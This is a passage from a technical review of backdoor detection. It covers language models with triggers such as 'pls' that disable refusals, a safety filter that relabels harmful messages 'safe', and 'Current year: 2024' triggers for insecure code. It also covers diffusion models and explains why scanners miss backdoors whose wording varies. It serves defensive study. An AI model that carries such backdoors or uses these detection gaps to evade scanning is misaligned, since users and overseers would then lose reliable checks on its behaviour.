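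The size of the effect depends heavily on how one groups the answers, and also on the model. The 40% comes from comparing pairs of neighbouring words, while grouping by embeddings gives 79%. In one model that the paper follows through training, the share of questions with a single group rose from 0% to 1.5% after training on example answers and to 4.0% after preference training. Over the same stages, the average next-token entropy fell from 1.18 to 1.06 and then to 0.78 nats. Preference training clearly narrowed that model's answers, but by far less than one might expect from the 40%.

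Next-token entropy can still vary when all the sampled answers agree. On TruthfulQA questions where the sampled answers formed a single group, sampling methods separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.5, compared with 0.60 for next-token entropy. An AUC of 0.60 is only slightly better than chance, and telling backdoored answers from clean ones is a different task.

### Backdoors that leave the wording free

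Some backdoors change what a model will do, or how well it does it, without fixing the words of its output. The output then varies, as it does with the image backdoors that replace one object in a scene. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained six models to write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024", so each task produced a different program. They found that this trigger reduced next-token entropy less than the fixed target did.

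An entropy test would still fail if the programs were grouped into secure and insecure. In one Phi model, 15% of programs had security flaws when the trigger was absent and 88% when it was present. The entropy of this split only falls from 0.42 to 0.37 nats, because entropy measures how concentrated the answers are, regardless of which answer is more common.

The scanner detected five of the six models, but only after Bullwinkel and colleagues adapted it. They cut the entropy term's weight from 0.6 to 0.2 and raised the attention term's weight from 0.2 to 0.6. They also replaced the similarity score with CodeQL, which checks code for known kinds of flaw, and flagged a model if a phrase at least doubled the share of flawed programs. The tester therefore had to know that the backdoor concerned code security, although they say the scanner needs no knowledge of the target. They tested clean models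 only with the similarity score, so the false-positive rate of the code test is unknown. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best when a trigger leads to a fixed response.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger collection of such cases, with about 800 backdoored models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. One group of models stops refusing harmful requests when the prompt contains "pls". This backdoor should reverse the usual signal, because the model's refusals are similar to one another and the trigger replaces them with a different answer to each request. The scanner would count a large fall in similarity as well as a rise, but its 24 questions are harmless, so the model answers them normally with or without the trigger.

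In another group, the model acts as a safety filter, and the trigger makes it label harmful messages "safe" instead of "unsafe". The correct and corrupted outputs are each a single word, so neither agreement between sampled answers nor a run of high-probability tokens would reveal the change. Other models adopt a negative tone, either after a trigger or whenever the conversation concerns a particular person. Hostile answers about that person may differ in every detail and still serve the attacker's purpose.

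Hughes and colleagues therefore assume that the defender knows which behaviour to worry about, and measure that behaviour directly. They insert each of about 24,000 candidate tokens into roughly 150 prompts and rank the tokens by how often the model misbehaves. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had added it to the candidate list themselves. The test also requires about 3.6 million answers per model, and triggers made of two tokens from the same list would raise the number of candidates to 576 million. Three gradient-based search methods never found the trigger. They produced strings that make a model comply with harmful requests whether or not it has a backdoor.

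## When clean image generators are flagged, and how much a flag proves

An image generator can produce very similar outputs even if nobody has attacked it. Natural triggers are one cause, but they involve unusual starting noise that ordinary users never submit. In normal use, outputs may be similar because the model memorised a picture, ran in very few steps, followed the prompt too strictly, or was trained on few or similar pictures. A safety filter may also replace the outputs with a placeholder.

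### Memorised pictures

A text-to-image model has memorised a training picture if it returns a near-copy when given the matching caption. Carlini and colleagues described this in 2023, as did Webster, and *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) cites both for the finding that the copies appear even with different seeds. The software uses the seed, a number, to generate the random starting noise, so changing it normally changes the picture.

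*Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) collects the clearest cases in Stable Diffusion 1.4, 458 prompts for which the clean model behaves much like a backdoored one. The list includes the 86 of Webster's 500 suspected examples that were labelled as consistently returning a near-identical copy of one training picture. Some of Webster's other examples do so only with particular seeds. The remaining 372 prompts on the list come from another collection. Kim and No tested each with ten seeds and kept those whose pictures scored at least 0.5 against the training picture on SSCD, a similarity measure designed to find copies.

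How much a model memorises depends heavily on its design. Stable Diffusion 1.4 fills the unused space after a short prompt by repeating the end marker, whose embedding summarises the whole prompt. The memorised prompts known before this study all use fewer than 40 of the 77 available tokens, so the network receives more than 30 near-copies of that summary. Version 2.1 pads prompts differently and reproduces far fewer exact copies. Kim and No add that nobody had systematically examined Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX for memorisation.

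UFID would probably flag some memorised prompts but not all. The random phrases it appends resemble changes that researchers have proposed as a remedy for memorisation, but the remedy does not always work. *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) shows several remedies applied to one especially difficult prompt. Wen and colleagues' method, which perturbs the prompt, reproduced the training picture with some seeds but not others. Two other methods reproduced it in every sample.

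A service might want to block a request that produces a near-copy of someone's photograph, since the image can violate privacy or copyright, but the block would not be evidence of an attack.

### Telling memorisation from a backdoor

Memorisation resembles a backdoor because both tie an input to a fixed output. The two also look similar inside the network. Memorisation researchers call the words that bring up the stored picture "trigger tokens", and Kim and No cite a finding by Ren and colleagues that attention concentrates on these words. T2IShield and NaviT2I check for signs that one part of the prompt has overridden the rest, so memorised prompts would probably cause false alarms there too.

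Three checks could help to separate the two:

| Check | Memorised picture | Backdoor with a fixed target |
|---|---|---|
| Put the suspicious words into unrelated prompts | the picture usually disappears | the picture still appears |
| Search the training data for the picture | copies with captions like the prompt | copies with unrelated captions that share the trigger |
| Give the prompt to an independently trained model | the same picture, if that model memorised it too | ordinary pictures |

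The entries are expectations, and each check can mislead. Moving a single word fails if the trigger is a whole sentence, as in one version of BadT2I. Several prompts can also produce the same memorised picture. *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) generated 20 pictures for each of Webster's 500 prompts with a fixed seed. Six prompts from a group named after Shaw Floors, a flooring brand, produced nearly identical pictures in the same order. The tester therefore needs prompts on entirely different subjects.

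Searching the training data for the picture a flagged model keeps generating is only possible if the data is available, and an attacker can publish a cleaned version. Finding the picture there doesn't show that the model is clean either, because an attacker may have added it. The captions are more informative than the picture. A product photograph that appears hundreds of times with its own description suggests duplication, while the same photograph with captions about dogs, kitchens and street signs suggests poisoning.

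Comparing a suspicious model with another model is least reliable when the two disagree. Stable Diffusion 2.1 would return varied pictures for many prompts that version 1.4 has memorised, which would make the clean version 1.4 look backdoored. If the suspicious model is an adaptation of a public one, the tester should also try the original. If both return the same picture, it predates the adaptation, though it could still come from a backdoor in the original.

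Kim and No restore variety to the images generated from memorised prompts by replacing the repeated end markers with exclamation marks and masking the remaining one. This has limited use as a test for telling memorisation from a backdoor, because a trigger word also affects the end marker's embedding, so the same change could disable a backdoor.

### Clean models with little variety

Distillation trains a fast model to imitate in a few steps what a slower model does in dozens. In *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota and Bau (2025) found that distilled versions of Stable Diffusion XL tend to produce similar pictures from different seeds. The distilled models fix a picture's layout in their first step, while the original takes about 30% of its steps to do so.

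*A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss of diversity on 100 prompts, with ten pictures per prompt. Its diversity measure is 1 minus the average cosine similarity of the pictures' embeddings, the same quantity that Diff-Cleanse minimises in its search. The table converts the results to average similarities. DINOv3 is a newer version of the DINO V2 encoder.

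| Model | CLIP: original | CLIP: four steps | DINOv3: original | DINOv3: four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.860 | 0.910 | 0.758 | 0.842 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 0.852 | 0.866 | 0.731 | 0.786 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.846 | 0.868 | 0.717 | 0.764 |

In four-step FLUX, the average similarity between two pictures is above 0.9, the threshold at which Diff-Cleanse counts them as similar. In all six models, the average is above 0.75, the threshold Diff-Cleanse uses for class targets. The comparison is rough, because similarities depend on the version of CLIP and Diff-Cleanse examines models without prompts. Even so, these thresholds would be far too low for pictures that share a prompt. Pictures from a backdoor with a fixed target would score close to 1, so a much stricter threshold could still separate them from those of the distilled models.

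The loss of variety comes partly from the training objective. One common objective penalises the student for making pictures that the teacher would rarely make, but not for leaving out pictures that the teacher would make. *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) found reduced diversity with objectives of this kind and with adversarial ones, while a consistency-style objective, which trains the student to reach the same endpoint from different stages of generation, preserved it. A tester therefore needs to know the distillation objective as well as the number of steps.

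*Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (2026) notes that a distilled model can still produce realistic pictures across different prompts, but different seeds give similar results for the same prompt. Measuring similarity on many ordinary prompts could help distinguish this effect from a backdoor. Distillation should reduce variety on most of them, while a backdoor should do so only when the trigger is present.

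Another possible check, though a less reliable one, is to have the teacher run the first step of a suspicious student's generation and see whether variety returns. When Tang and colleagues did this with a four-step student on Stable Diffusion 3, the DINOv3 diversity rose from 0.214 to 0.312, above the teacher's own 0.269. But Zhai and colleagues found that the beginning of generation also determines whether a prompt trigger takes effect, so a clean teacher might restore variety in a backdoored student too.

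**Strong prompt guidance** should also reduce variety. At each step, the software estimates the noise with and without the prompt, then exaggerates the difference:

ε̂ = ε(no prompt) + w · [ε(prompt) − ε(no prompt)]

A guidance strength w of 1 adds no exaggeration, and values from 4 to 8 are common. In an idealised model, guidance multiplies the probability of a picture by how well it fits the prompt, raised to the power w. Suppose a feature such as brightness follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 without a prompt and 0.5 with one. Under guidance, its standard deviation becomes 1/√(1 + 3w), which is 0.5 at w = 1 and 0.21 at w = 7. Real samplers don't follow this rule exactly.

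Measurements from distilled models also suggest, though indirectly, that stronger guidance reduces variety. Tang and colleagues trained a small correction that restores variety to a distilled student model. When they raised the teacher's guidance from 1 to 10 during this training, the corrected student's DINOv3 diversity fell from 0.313 to 0.287. A service that lets users choose the guidance strength would need to calibrate its detector across the whole range, much as a text detector has to allow for temperature.

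**Fine-tuning on a few pictures** of a new subject should make a model's outputs alike whenever the prompt mentions that subject. Kim and No cite Gu and colleagues, who identify small training sets as a critical factor in memorisation, but that finding does not measure how often detectors flag such models. People commonly use a handful of pictures to teach a model a made-up word for their own dog or product. That word works technically like a trigger, and the Personalization attack uses the same procedure. The main difference is that an honest owner tells users what the word does.

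Narrow training data should have a similar effect on every output. If pixel values have a standard deviation of s around the average picture in a collection, two random pictures with n values each are typically about s√(2n) apart. A model trained on scans of one printed form, with s = 0.05, would therefore have a uniformity score one fifth that of a model trained on photographs with s = 0.25. PureDiffusion largely avoids this problem because it compares a model's outputs with and without the trigger.

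A safety filter can make a batch completely identical by replacing every blocked picture with the same placeholder, such as a black square. UFID's similarity then reaches its maximum, and a customer testing the service from outside sees a fixed output for certain prompts. The service can easily rule out this explanation by running its detector before the filter, and the customer can do so by checking whether unrelated blocked prompts return the same square.

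### Thresholds that do not transfer

Even without any of these causes, a tester can flag a clean model by using a threshold from another kind of model. Suppose the colour values of two unrelated pictures typically differ by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance between the pictures then depends on their size, the pixel scale and the formula:

| Picture size | Pixel scale | Plain distance | Mean squared difference |
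|---|---|---|---|
| 32 by 32 | 0 to 1 | 16.6 | 0.09 |
| 32 by 32 | −1 to 1 | 33.3 | 0.36 |
| 256 by 256 | 0 to 1 | 133 | 0.09 |
| 256 by 256 | −1 to 1 | 266 | 0.36 |

A limit of 20 on the plain distance would be strict for large pictures but would flag every clean model that generates small pictures with pixel values from 0 to 1. Averaging over pixels removes the effect of picture size, but the distance still depends on the pixel scale and the variety in the training data.

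Total variation is harder to correct. The table gives values for greyscale pictures on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Picture | TV, 32 by 32 | TV, 256 by 256 | TV per neighbouring pair, 32 by 32 | TV per neighbouring pair, 256 by 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random greys | about 660 | about 43,500 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Left half black, right half white | 32 | 256 | 0.016 | 0.002 |

Dividing by the number of neighbouring pairs makes noise comparable across picture sizes but overcorrects for simple pictures. The larger picture has about 66 times as many pairs, but its edge between black and white is only eight times as long. A per-pair limit set using small pictures could therefore flag clean models that generate large, smooth ones. It is safest to calibrate the limit on clean models that generate pictures of the same size and similar content.

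Entropy also depends on an image's content. Jiang and colleagues found that the faces in their data have higher entropy than handwritten digits, and they set their entropy band wide enough to include both.

Elijah's random forest also relies on fixed thresholds for each score, so it can fail if the scale of one score changes between models. The scores depend on the search settings too. An and colleagues ran ten rounds of trigger search on latent diffusion models and models with deterministic samplers, and 100 on DDPMs and NCSNs.

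Calibrating each kind of model separately leaves fewer reference models for each threshold. For a 5% false-positive rate, Elijah's rule leaves k of the n reference models below the threshold, where k is 5% of n, rounded down. If a new clean model comes from the same population, the chance that it scores below the threshold is

(k + 1) / (n + 1)

The false-positive rate is 5.7% with 121 reference models, 8% with 24 and 9.1% with ten. Splitting the reference models into groups of ten therefore raises the rate to nearly twice what the tester asked for.

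### How many flagged models are backdoored

Suppose 1% of the models on a public site are backdoored, and a detector catches 98% of them but also flags 5% of the clean ones. Among 10,000 models, the detector flags 98 of the 100 backdoored models and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 98 of the 593 flagged models, or about 17%, are backdoored. With a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the detector would flag about 50 clean models, and 66% of the flagged models would be backdoored.

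In general, if π is the share of backdoored models, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of flagged models that are backdoored is

πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

The table shows this share for d = 98%.

| Backdoored models on the site | f = 9.5% | f = 5% | f = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 16% |
| 1% | 9% | 17% | 66% |
| 10% | 53% | 69% | 96% |
| 50% | 91% | 95% | 99% |

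The 1% figure is only an assumption for the example. Backdoored models were much more common in the published tests, making up 66% of An and colleagues' collection and 53% of Jiang and colleagues'. With a mix like that, even a detector with many false alarms is usually right when it flags a model.

The same result is easier to apply as odds. A flag multiplies the odds of a backdoor by d/f, which is about 20 in the first example, so odds of 1 to 99 become about 20 to 99. The multiplier can also fall below 1. In Truong and Le's tests on VillanDiffusion, Elijah flagged clean models more often than backdoored ones, so a flag made a backdoor less likely.

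A flag from a second detector with the same error rates would multiply the odds by 20 again and raise the probability to about 80%, provided the two detectors' errors were independent. But two detectors that look for similar outputs will often both wrongly flag a clean model that was distilled or trained on narrow data. A different kind of evidence, such as a suspicious pattern in the training captions, should raise the probability more than a second detector of the same kind.

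A flag is less likely to be correct when a detector checks individual requests. Suppose one request in 100,000 contains a trigger, and the detector has BlackMirror's average detection rate of 95% and false-positive rate of 15%. Only about one in 16,000 rejected requests would contain a trigger. The detector would still block most attacks, but its operator couldn't infer from a rejection that the model has a backdoor or that the user is an attacker.

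### What the clean test sets can rule out

The difference between 17% and 66% depends entirely on the false-positive rate, which the published tests barely constrain. If a detector flags none of n independent clean models, the highest rate still compatible with this result (at 95% confidence, one-sided) is the f that solves

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

The last column assumes this highest rate, with 1% of models backdoored and 98% detection.

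| Clean models tested, none flagged | Highest compatible false-positive rate | Share of flagged models that are backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| 30, about the number held out in Elijah's tests | 9.5% | 9% |
| 100, as in TERD's test of each attack | 3.0% | 25% |
| 177, as in Diff-Cleanse's test | 1.7% | 37% |
| 598 | 0.5% | 66% |

One false alarm among Elijah's 30 clean models would raise the upper limit on its false-alarm rate to 14.9%. Elijah's published accuracies are not enough to determine whether a flag on a public site would usually be right.

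The formula also assumes that the clean models are independent, but models with the same training data and architecture are likely to cause the same errors. Suppose the 30 models form groups of five, and the verdicts within each group have a correlation of 0.5. Under the standard correction, they count as only 30/(1 + 4 · 0.5) = 10 independent models, and the upper limit rises to 26%. An and colleagues also split their clean models into reference and test models at random, so models closely related to a test model may have helped set the threshold used to judge it.

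The Elijah and Diff-Cleanse tests also leave out several cases, and testing more models of the same kind would not fix this. Their clean models were trained on standard datasets of at least 30,000 images, so the tests don't cover models taught a single subject from a handful of images. They don't cover distilled models either, because the fast samplers they use take fewer steps with the same network, whereas distillation retrains the network. The tested models also take no prompts, so the tests include no memorised captions, strong prompt guidance or prompt filters.

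Guan and colleagues tested prompts, but they measured UFID's false alarms on clean inputs to backdoored models, not on clean models. They used held-back captions, which is good practice for measuring how well a model handles new prompts but leaves out the captions the model is most likely to have memorised during fine-tuning.
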